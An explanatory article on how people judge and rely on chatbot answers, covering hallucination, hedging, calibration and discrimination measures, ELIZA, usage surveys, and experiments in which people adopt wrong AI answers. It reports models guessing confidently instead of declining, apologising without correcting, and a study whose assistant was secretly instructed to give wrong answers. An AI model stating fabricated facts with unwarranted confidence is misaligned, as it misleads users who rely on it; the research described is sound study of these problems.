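# Trust in chatbot answers and what people expect of a speaker

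## Why a well-worded chatbot answer is hard to judge

A chatbot is a computer program that replies to questions and requests in ordinary language. Widely used chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which are programs that developers train on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. People ask chatbots for facts, instructions and advice, and the answers are in clear, grammatical prose whether their content is right or wrong. Psychologists and computer scientists study how users decide when to accept these answers, and how often they decide badly. Philosophers study what happens to ordinary expectations of speakers when a statement, a promise or an apology can be made without anyone being accountable for it.

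The following exchange is invented but ordinary. A man asks a chatbot how to start the descaling programme on his coffee machine. The reply is to hold down the two left-hand buttons for five seconds. He tries this, nothing happens, and he types that it did not work. The next reply contains an apology for the confusion and an instruction to go to the "Maintenance" menu, but his machine has no screen and therefore no menus.

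OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a similar real case, but without the apology. ("Hallucination" is the field's word for a plausible but false statement from a language model.) The company's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the PhD dissertation of Adam Kalai, a member of their team. It gave three different titles in a confident tone, all of them wrong, and then three wrong dates for his birthday.

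The man with the coffee machine has two separate grounds for complaint. The first is that he acted on false answers, though one can ask whether he should have, given what he could see at the time. The second is the apology he received. When a repairman apologises for a wrong instruction, the customer learns that the repairman has taken in the mistake, minds it a little, and will probably be more careful with the next instruction. Here the next instruction was no better. The man could use the manual to check whether each answer was right, but not to find out what the apology meant, even if the next instruction had been correct.

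### How a language model produces text

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The model learns these probabilities mainly in pretraining, the first stage of training. During pretraining, it repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of existing writing, while an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to improve the predictions.

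OpenAI points out that the text a model learns from isn't labelled true or false, so the model has only examples of fluent language. Spelling and closing brackets follow consistent patterns, so errors in them disappear as models grow, but arbitrary facts follow no pattern. OpenAI compares this to image recognition. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs using millions of labelled photographs, but if the labels gave each pet's birthday instead, no algorithm could learn to predict them, however advanced, because birthdays are essentially random.

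Manuals are full of sentences telling the reader to hold some button for some number of seconds, so the form of such a sentence is easy to get right. The correct button for this particular coffee machine, however, may appear in only one manual. A chatbot can therefore produce a fluent instruction even when it has no information about which button is correct. The apology probably has a similar origin, since people who are told they have made a mistake very often write that they are sorry, which makes an apology a likely continuation.

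Later stages of training should remove false statements of this kind, but they do so only in part. OpenAI attributes much of the problem to how the field scores its models. Most tests count only right answers, so a model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point if it guesses a date and no chance if it declines. Over 365 such questions, a model that always guesses will average one point and 364 false statements, and it will rank above a model that always declines. OpenAI gives an example from its own models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. A 2025 successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. On accuracy alone, the older model looks slightly better, though it made almost three times as many errors.

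Newer models still guess often. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, reports a "hallucination rate" on difficult factual questions, which is the percentage of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. A rate of 50% does not mean that half of all the model's answers are false. In September 2026 the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 51% at its highest effort setting, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI argues that such guessing is not inevitable, because a model can decline when it is uncertain. But when a chatbot does guess, the wording of its answer gives the user no sign of it.

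### Fluency and accuracy

Fluency is how smooth, well-formed and easy to read a text is, whether or not it is true. When people speak, fluency and accuracy go together often enough for listeners to use one as a sign of the other. Someone who half-remembers the way to the station slows down, corrects himself and says "I think it's the second left". The cue is far from perfect, since a practised liar can sound fluent and an expert can mumble, but listeners can use it without effort.

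A typed message lacks some of the cues that people use to understand a speaker. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1967) observed in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that gestures, intonation and pauses all help understanding in conversation, and that readers of telegrams have none of them. Hedges such as "perhaps", "it is likely that" and "I think" do survive in writing. Chatbots use them too, so it matters whether their hedges carry information.

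In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They instructed each model to answer briefly and to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they sampled more of its answers to the same question and counted how many contradicted the sentence, treating no contradictions as full confidence. For each hedge, they then averaged the confidence of all the sentences that contained it. This test is generous because a model could use "perhaps" quite differently from a person and still pass, provided it used the word consistently.

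A hedge's average confidence predicted the confidence of new sentences fairly well within one set of questions, but less well across sets. For GPT-5, on a scale from 0 to 1, the average was off by 0.11 when the questions came from the same set and by 0.26 when they came from a different one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges also had very similar averages, which leaves little room for error and little for a reader to learn. Most models kept their hedges in roughly the same order of confidence from one set to the next, though much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for one model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 0.88 to 0.27 (1 would mean an identical order). A reader can apparently learn something from whether a chatbot hedges, but much less from which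 hedge it uses. Even then, the reader learns only about the model's agreement with itself, and a model can repeat the same false answer every time.

A model's internal probabilities are a better guide to whether its answer is right than the wording, which is what users ordinarily see. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared several measures of a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The internal probabilities were the best calibrated, meaning they most closely matched how often the answers were right. Confidence expressed in words did worse, and confidence the model stated as a number did worst. Calibration was also better in English than in the other languages.

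### Trust, reliance, accountability, liability

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a source will be helpful when it could let one down. Reliance is the act of using the source's answer, whatever one feels about it. The man may rely on the chatbot and press the buttons without trusting it, because he loses nothing by trying. His sister may trust chatbots and still call the manufacturer before she pours anything into an expensive machine. Asking people how much they trust a chatbot therefore measures something different from counting how often they take its answers.

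Accountability means being open to questions, blame or sanction for what one has said or done. Suppose a neighbour tells a man to use vinegar for descaling, and the vinegar ruins the seals. He can ask her where she got the idea and be cross with her, and she will have to respond. She probably owes him no money. Liability, a legal duty to bear the cost of a harm, is more likely to come up if a repair firm gave him the same advice for a fee, and the firm could meet that duty by paying him, without anyone there explaining or regretting anything. If the advice came from a chatbot, he can complain and will very likely get an apology, but the program loses nothing by having been wrong. Whether the company that runs it must explain or pay is a separate matter.

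In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) also distinguish the trust people feel from the trust a system deserves. They contrast chatbots with factory automation, where operators have formal training, know roughly what the equipment can and cannot do, and come to trust it by watching it perform. Chatbot users have little of this. According to Gulati and Oliver, they rely on shortcuts, above all fluency, and take smooth, relevant sentences as a sign of reliability. They expect that honest disclosure of error rates could lower people's trust, since ignorance helps to sustain it. They suggest thinking of a chatbot as a highly skilled salesperson who pursues objectives set by the deploying company but lacks a human salesperson's moral accountability. Their position paper draws on earlier research, and they call for studies to measure the gap between felt and deserved trust.

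### ELIZA

People responded to fluent programs as if to a listener long before large language models existed. Weizenbaum (1966) described ELIZA, a program he had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that held typed conversations by matching patterns. It searched the user's sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it and reassembled the pieces by a fixed rule. For example, it could answer "I am" followed by any phrase with "How long have you been" followed by the same phrase. Weizenbaum compared this to a foreigner who has understood only the first two words of a sentence but wants to appear interested. If the program found no keyword, it printed a remark without content or returned to something earlier in the conversation.

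In the best-known version, DOCTOR, the rules imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose the role because a therapist can plausibly seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. In the sample conversation Weizenbaum printed about sixty years ago, the program even replies that it is sorry to hear the user is depressed, copying the word "depressed" from the user's own line.

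The episode with the secretary appeared in print a year later. She had watched Weizenbaum work on the program for a long time and knew that it was a machine. One day she asked to try it, typed a few sentences, then turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" Weizenbaum took this as evidence of how well the program kept up an illusion of understanding. By 1976 he had gone further and wrote of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Berry and Ciston (2024) quote this passage in their history of the anecdote and note that later writers tend to confuse the secretary with the unnamed "young lady" of the sample conversation.

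The story is weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. It is a single incident, told by the program's author, and the secretary may have wanted to type something personal without her employer reading it, even if she didn't believe the program understood her. The term "ELIZA effect" is still used for the tendency to read more understanding into a program's words than its workings justify.

Weizenbaum was uneasy about the way DOCTOR kept the conversation going by concealing its misunderstandings. People sometimes do this out of politeness, but he wrote that "we cannot afford to elevate this occasional tactic to a universal strategy". He built a second version of ELIZA with a script meant to expose gaps in its understanding. When a user asked for the area of a ball, the program first checked whether to treat the ball as a circle and, after the user said no, as a sphere.

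ELIZA had hardly any facts to offer, so its users had little to rely on. Large language models can write at length, and often correctly, on almost any subject. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) discuss Descartes, who held that no machine could arrange words to suit the endless variety of circumstances that people respond to. He regarded that ability as the only reliable outward sign of thought. Freire and colleagues argue that language models have, in practice, separated the ability from thought. They call the result "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. Knowing that the other party is a program may not be enough to stop this effect.

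The philosophers Cappelen and Dever argue that the impression of talking to someone soon wears off with ELIZA but persists with a modern model, and they consider this a real difference between the two. Freire and colleagues reply that the persistence doesn't show whether the impression is correct, and that better performance could simply make the ELIZA effect stronger.

### How many people use chatbots for information

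In the United States, 49% of adults use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. The share was 33% in 2024, when Pew worded the question somewhat differently.

| Use of AI chatbots | Share of all US adults |
| --- | --- |
| Any use | 49% |
| Daily use | 24% |
| To search for information | 42% |
| To get medical advice | 20% |
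| To get news | 13% |

Sixty percent of respondents read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, and another 10% are unsure whether they do. So some people who never use a chatbot still read the same kind of text.

Users are mostly content with chatbots. In the Pew survey, 28% of adults said chatbots make them better informed, and 5% said chatbots make them less informed. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) found in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that nearly everyone who uses chatbots for health information considers it helpful. These ratings are weak evidence of whether people rely on chatbots wisely, because someone who accepts a false answer and never finds out will also call it helpful. Non-users are warier. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report from Pew's February survey that a majority of non-users cite possible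 inaccuracy as a reason, though lack of interest is the most common one.

Experiments can test whether people rely on chatbots when they should. Researchers can show people answers, some of them false, and record what they believe and do. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes one such experiment, in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar had 477 people ask a chatbot a health question. The chatbot gave false information, including the claim that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Many studies of this general kind provide evidence about reliance, though they disagree in places.

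There is much less evidence on the question about the apology. What an apology is and whether a program can make one are philosophical questions. Researchers could in principle observe whether years of chatbot apologies change what people expect from one another, given enough time and a comparison group that has avoided chatbots. The MIT researcher Deb Roy claims in an essay that they do, but for now the case rests mainly on argument.

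## Calibrated trust and how it is measured

Whether someone trusts a chatbot too much depends on how often the chatbot is right. Researchers ask people how confident they are in each answer, as a percentage, and compare those ratings with the share of answers that were right. People can be too confident in a chatbot overall, or they can judge its overall accuracy about right but still not know which answers to doubt.

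Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A person is perfectly calibrated if 80% of the answers she feels 80% sure of are right, and the same holds at every other level of confidence. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A person discriminates well if she feels surer of the right answers than of the wrong ones, even if her confidence is too high or too low overall.

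Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a user feels 80% sure of every answer. He is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because he is as sure of the 20 wrong answers as of the 80 right ones. If he has time to look up ten answers, he can't use his confidence to choose which ones.

### Calibration error and AUROC

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence (say 0–10%, 10–20% and so on). In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

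$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\,conf_m - acc_m\,\right|$$

Here N is the number of answers, M is the number of bins, n_m is the number of answers in bin m, and conf_m and acc_m are the average confidence and the accuracy in that bin. The user above put all 100 answers in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so his ECE is 0.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which many papers shorten to AUC) measures discrimination. Take one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the person was more confident in the right one, with a tie counting as half:

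$$AUROC = \frac{\text{pairs with more confidence in the right answer} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tied pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A score of 1 means perfect discrimination, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The user who feels 80% sure of everything scores 0.5, because every pair is a tie.

A second user reads the same 100 answers. She feels 90% sure of 60 of them, and 54 of those are right. She feels 50% sure of the other 40, and 26 of those are right. Her confidence matches her accuracy in the upper bin and is 15 points too low in the lower one, so her ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06. There are 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. She is more confident in the right one in 54 × 14 = 756 pairs and equally confident in 688, which count half, so her AUROC is (756 + 344) / 1,600, or about 0.69.

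Her ECE is slightly worse than the first user's, but her doubts are much more useful for deciding which answers to check. If she looks up the 40 answers she doubts, she will find 14 of the 20 errors. The first user, picking 40 answers at random, would find about 8.

ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Terminology varies between papers too. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), for example, uses "calibration" for how well confidence ranks the answers, which is discrimination in the sense used here. The difference matters because calibration and discrimination can move in opposite directions. Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests, improved the discrimination of models' internal probabilities but worsened their calibration.

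### People's confidence and the model's own

The best-known use of both measures on chatbot answers is an experiment published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. They gave 40 questions to each of 301 people in the United States. Each question came with a model's answer and, in most cases, its explanation, and participants estimated the probability that the answer was right.

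GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions. The researchers measured each model's confidence as a probability, which participants never saw. For the multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option, relative to the other options. For the trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

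These are the results for the 122 people who read the models' ordinary explanations:

| Model | ECE, model | ECE, people | AUROC, model | AUROC, people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

People did only a little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' internal probabilities distinguished them considerably better. People were also clearly overconfident on the multiple-choice questions. Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging answers about it.

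The finding of overconfidence is the less secure one. The researchers chose questions to cover all levels of model confidence about evenly, so the set contained more hard questions than usual. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. A participant with an accurate idea of the model's usual performance would therefore have looked overconfident. The choice of questions can't explain why people were so much worse than the model at ranking the answers, since both ranked the same ones.

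Another 179 people saw answers of different lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer, in a sentence of about nine words. People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers alone. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue.

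The same experiment varied how sure the wording sounded. When the wording matched GPT-3.5's internal confidence, people's AUROC was 0.69, up from 0.59 with ordinary explanations. The researchers simulated this condition by keeping only the ratings where wording and confidence matched, using cut-offs fitted to the same data, so the gain in real use could be smaller. Participants could sometimes tell that an answer was doubtful, but the answers they chose instead were no more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they gave a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

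All three models are now old, and there seems to be no direct replication on 2026 models. The closest large study is *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), with 1,364 participants. Those who saw a model's answers became more confident in their own, especially if they also saw how confident the model was. Confidence in one's own answers is different from confidence in the model, so this supports the earlier result only indirectly.

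Newer models probably affect the two findings differently. Overconfidence should shrink as models improve, even if people judge answers much as they do now, because a person who feels 90% sure of everything is well calibrated once the model is right 90% of the time. Discrimination, or telling right answers from wrong ones, doesn't improve in the same way. It may even become harder if the remaining errors are the ones that look most like right answers.

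### Measuring what people do with an answer

Confidence ratings measure an attitude, and people don't always act on it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' scores on a trust questionnaire and how often they followed an AI's advice. Differences in trust therefore accounted for only about 18% of the differences in behaviour. Some people with low trust checked the evidence instead, and one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

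Researchers can count how often people's final answers agree with the AI, but this count mixes two things. Someone who agrees with the AI may have taken its advice, or may have thought the same all along. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate these by having each person answer twice. The person gives an answer, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. If the first answer and the advice agree, the case drops out, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. Four outcomes remain:

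| First answer | AI's advice | What the person does | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps first answer | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps first answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance |

Two ratios summarise the outcomes. Relative AI reliance is the proportion of times the person switched to the AI's answer when their own was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance is the proportion of times the person kept their own answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Both run from 0 to 1, and a person who could always tell right advice from wrong would score 1 on each.

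In an invented example, a woman judges whether each of 100 emails is a scam. She gets 60 right on her own, and the AI gets 80 right. Both are right on 50 emails and both are wrong on 10, and she keeps her answer on all of these. Only the AI is right on another 30, and she switches to its answer on 21 of them. Only she is right on the last 10, and she keeps her answer on 4 of them.

- Relative AI reliance: 21 / 30 = 0.70
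- Relative self-reliance: 4 / 10 = 0.40
- Final score: 50 + 21 + 4 = 75 right

A simple count of agreement would overstate how well she uses the AI's advice. Her final answer matches the AI's on 71 of the 80 emails where the AI was right (89%), but on 50 of those she had the right answer before she saw the advice.

Suppose a person scores 60 alone and 75 with advice from an AI that scores 80 by itself. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate, in terms of performance, only when the person with the AI does better than either would alone, so her reliance doesn't qualify. Accepting every suggestion wouldn't qualify either, since it would only match the AI's score, and it would give her a relative self-reliance of 0. But if she can't tell good advice from bad, accepting everything is her best policy, because the AI is right more often than she is. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for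 Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) criticises the usual definitions of appropriate reliance for lacking a formal statistical basis. It separates losses caused by following advice too often or too rarely from losses caused by being unable to judge when to follow it.

The two ratios need to be read together, as the original experiment shows. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that the AI's advice was wrong half the time. Among people who saw only the advice, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. This means they switched to right advice in 30% of cases and to wrong advice in 28%, so they mostly kept their first answer whatever the AI advised. The researchers nevertheless took the 72% as a sign that people could often recognise wrong advice. When the influential words in each review were highlighted,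 people switched to right advice in 39% of cases and to wrong advice in 31%, which suggests they could tell the two apart a little. The task was also close to guesswork, since people working alone were right only about 55% of the time.

An overall score can hide the same problem. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise the score, even if they have learned nothing about when to follow it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the share of cases in which people relied on it appropriately by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them. Explanations can also shift the two ratios in opposite directions. In *Evaluating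 the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples increased correct switching and reduced correct refusal.

Rates of over-reliance from different studies are often not comparable. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. Ten used the ratios above, and another ten used an older approach that counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even when the person was wrong to begin with. The woman with the emails over-relied in 16 of 20 cases (80%) under the older approach, but in 6 of 10 (60%) under Schemmer's scheme. The remaining two studies used a third approach, in which switching from a wrong answer to a right one is called "beneficial over-reliance". Most of the 22 studies tested people with no expertise in the task, and seven used a simulated AI.

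The two-answer scheme suits a chatbot less well than a program that labels hotel reviews. The man with the coffee machine asked because he had no first answer to keep or give up. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a conversation with a chatbot has no single moment of decision. One reply can be partly right, and for advice about a career or a relationship there may be no agreed right answer. They propose tracking how much of a chatbot's text people adopt, whether they check it, and whether they achieve what they wanted. They also propose experiments with errors planted in the answers. The ratios remain most informative for closed factual questions, which supply much of the evidence on over-reliance.

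### What trust should be calibrated to

A user's confidence in an answer should match the probability that the answer is right, given what the user can know about it, including which chatbot produced it and what kind of question was asked. A general opinion about how reliable "AI" is is not enough, because models differ too much.

Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate in effect measures how often a model guesses on the questions it fails to answer correctly. Its *All evaluations* lists a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. In November 2026 the firm put the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort at 59%.

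To see what this means for a user, take two imaginary models that each answer 60 of 100 hard questions correctly. The model with a guess rate of 59% gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16 questions. A user who receives an answer from it should be about 71% sure of it, since 60 of its 84 answers are right. The model with a guess rate of 4% gives about 2 wrong answers and declines 38 questions, so its user should be about 97% sure. Both models know the same amount, and their answers may read equally well. (Real models differ in how much they know too, and everyday questions are easier than these, so the percentages are only an illustration.)

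A chatbot can know more than others and still guess more. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, Grok 4 had the highest share of correct answers, but Claude 4.1 Opus came first on the overall index, which subtracts points for wrong answers, because it guessed less. Users also can't assume that a new version of a chatbot will guess less than the last. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a higher guessing rate than GPT-6 Astra (59% compared with 51%).

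People can learn how far to rely on a system by using it, but what they learn depends on how it errs. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people use an AI tool to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. People's reliance became more appropriate over time with a version trained on balanced data, but a version trained on too many dengue cases disrupted this improvement. The study was small, and participants repeated one narrow task. A chatbot user may ask about subjects as different as tax and a rash, and so has far less chance to learn how accurate the answers are on either.

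### How far a model's own confidence can help

Models' internal probabilities distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than people do, so developers could protect users by having a chatbot decline to answer whenever its confidence falls below some threshold. But right and wrong answers often have similar confidence scores, so a threshold that removes most of the wrong answers also removes many right ones.

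Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, estimate how many correct answers a model must withhold to reduce its errors. In the studies they review, AUROC for models' confidence signals on realistic factual questions mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of questions wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers, so its user would see about 36 correct answers per 100 questions instead of 75. With an AUROC of 0.85, the loss is still about 28%. It falls below 5% only when AUROC reaches about 0.95, which no method they know of achieves on such questions. They argue that developers are often unwilling to accept these losses, so the models keep guessing.

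Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may lack the information needed to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. They point out that tools for detecting false statements from a model's internal activity work poorly on material unlike what they were built on, and that models make some errors with high internal confidence. In another experiment, researchers trained models to confess to breaking safety rules, but the habit did not extend to factual errors. These findings are reasonable evidence that the problem is hard, but they don't establish that it is permanent, and they mostly concern models that answer obscure questions from memory, without searching the web.

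Gemini 4 Argon's guess rate of 4% is not clearly a counterexample, because a model can reach a low guess rate in two ways. It can separate what it knows from what it doesn't, or it can decline a great many questions, including ones it would have got right. The guess rate alone doesn't show which happened, because it leaves out the right answers that the model withheld.

Users can ask a chatbot how sure it is, but its reply is a weaker guide than its internal probabilities, which they can't see. A preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), found that current models, like people, are on average more confident than accurate. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Two models did beat the study's human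 tester.

Discrimination is again the harder part. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study in which models guessed an author's age, five of the six models stated confidence that was either unrelated to whether an answer was right or higher for wrong answers. The models differed consistently in how confident they were overall, so a high number mainly indicated which model had produced it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Among models that reason at length before answering, stated confidence was more closely related to the model's commitment to an answer than to the answer's correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set.

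Even an accurate confidence percentage would need explaining. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), everyone wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the number meant. Some took it as the probability that the answer was correct, others as the proportion of the answer that was accurate, and others as the proportion that came from the cited source. Someone with the second interpretation could see "80%" on a one-line answer about a coffee machine and conclude that most of the answer is true.

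## Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people who don't know an answer still decline to give one when an AI's answer is available. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants each saw six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always leave the answer blank or write "I don't know". Some could get an answer from an AI first.

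The researchers wanted the AI to give wrong answers. Chatbots are often right, so following one is often sensible, and an experimenter then has trouble telling good judgement from carelessness. The researchers therefore chose details too minor to appear much in online text, so a language model would probably have to make them up. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all of them wrong.

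### Six questions about films

In Study 1a (314 people), participants with access to the AI could send each question to the live model. They declined 6% of the questions, while people without the AI declined 36%. The model failed to respond to about one request in ten, so for Study 1b (310 people) the researchers stored three of its answers to each question and showed one at random to anyone who asked. In that study, people with the AI declined 3% of the questions, and people without it declined 44%.

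These two studies had no penalty for wrong answers, so someone who had just read that the team wears blue might as well type "blue". The scoring also counted even "green?" as an answer, so a low rate of declining is not very surprising. In Studies 2 to 4, about half of the participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering made sense only if they were more than 50% sure. Studies 3 and 4 showed a reminder of these rules with every question. Study 4 also displayed the AI's answer automatically, much as search engines display AI summaries.

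| Study | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

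People declined to answer far less often with the AI in every comparison, whether they had asked for its answer or found it on the screen. Participants declined less often overall in Study 2 (812 people), possibly because having to rate their confidence after each question encouraged them to guess. The researchers dropped the ratings for Study 3 (843 people) and Study 4 (853 people).

In Study 2, unpaid participants without the AI rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average and got 28% of the questions right, so their average confidence roughly matched their accuracy. With the AI, average confidence was 76, and they got 10% right. Among paid participants, average confidence was 38 without the AI and 74 with it.

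Across the unpaid groups in Studies 2 to 4, people got 27.5% of the questions right without the AI and 9.2% with it. Some people must have given up a right answer, or one they would have reached, for the AI's wrong one. The number of right answers could not have fallen if the AI had only encouraged people to guess where they would otherwise have declined to answer. Someone who copied every AI answer would score between 6% and 11%, close to the 9.2% observed, because one or two of the 18 stored answers would count as right. The answer key accepts "green" for the turtle in the animated film *Momo* and "white" for the football uniforms, and one stored answer said the turtle was green and another said the uniforms were white with dark blue trim.

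Payment helped somewhat. It reduced the number of questions, out of six, on which people asked the AI from 5.4 to 4.9 in Study 2 and from 5.3 to 4.5 in Study 3. It also raised the share of right answers among people with the AI in all three studies. (One sentence in the paper says payment helped when the AI was unavailable, but the figures for Studies 3 and 4 show the opposite.) Even so, paid participants with the AI answered far more often than was in their interest. At the rates in Study 2, they would lose about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with 7 cents for paid participants without it.

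Before collecting data for Studies 2 to 4, Marcoccia and colleagues publicly registered the prediction that payment would make people decline more often, but less so when the AI was available. They did not find this interaction in any of the three studies. In Study 3, for example, payment raised the rate of declining by 9 percentage points without the AI and by 6 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI and the payment seem to have affected declining independently, and the AI's effect was much larger.

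### Puzzles with a rigged assistant

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,372 participants, that used problems people can solve for themselves. The seven puzzles were adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

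Participants with access to the assistant, a version of GPT-4o, could consult it on each puzzle or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation each time.

In Study 1, 359 people attempted puzzles in a laboratory. Those without the assistant solved 45.8% of them. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to give right advice and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong advice. These figures include the puzzles on which people didn't consult the assistant, almost half of the total. Average confidence was 77% with the assistant and 65% without it, even though its advice was wrong about half the time. People who happened to get more wrong advice were not measurably less confident.

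When people did consult the assistant, they usually followed it:

| Group | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

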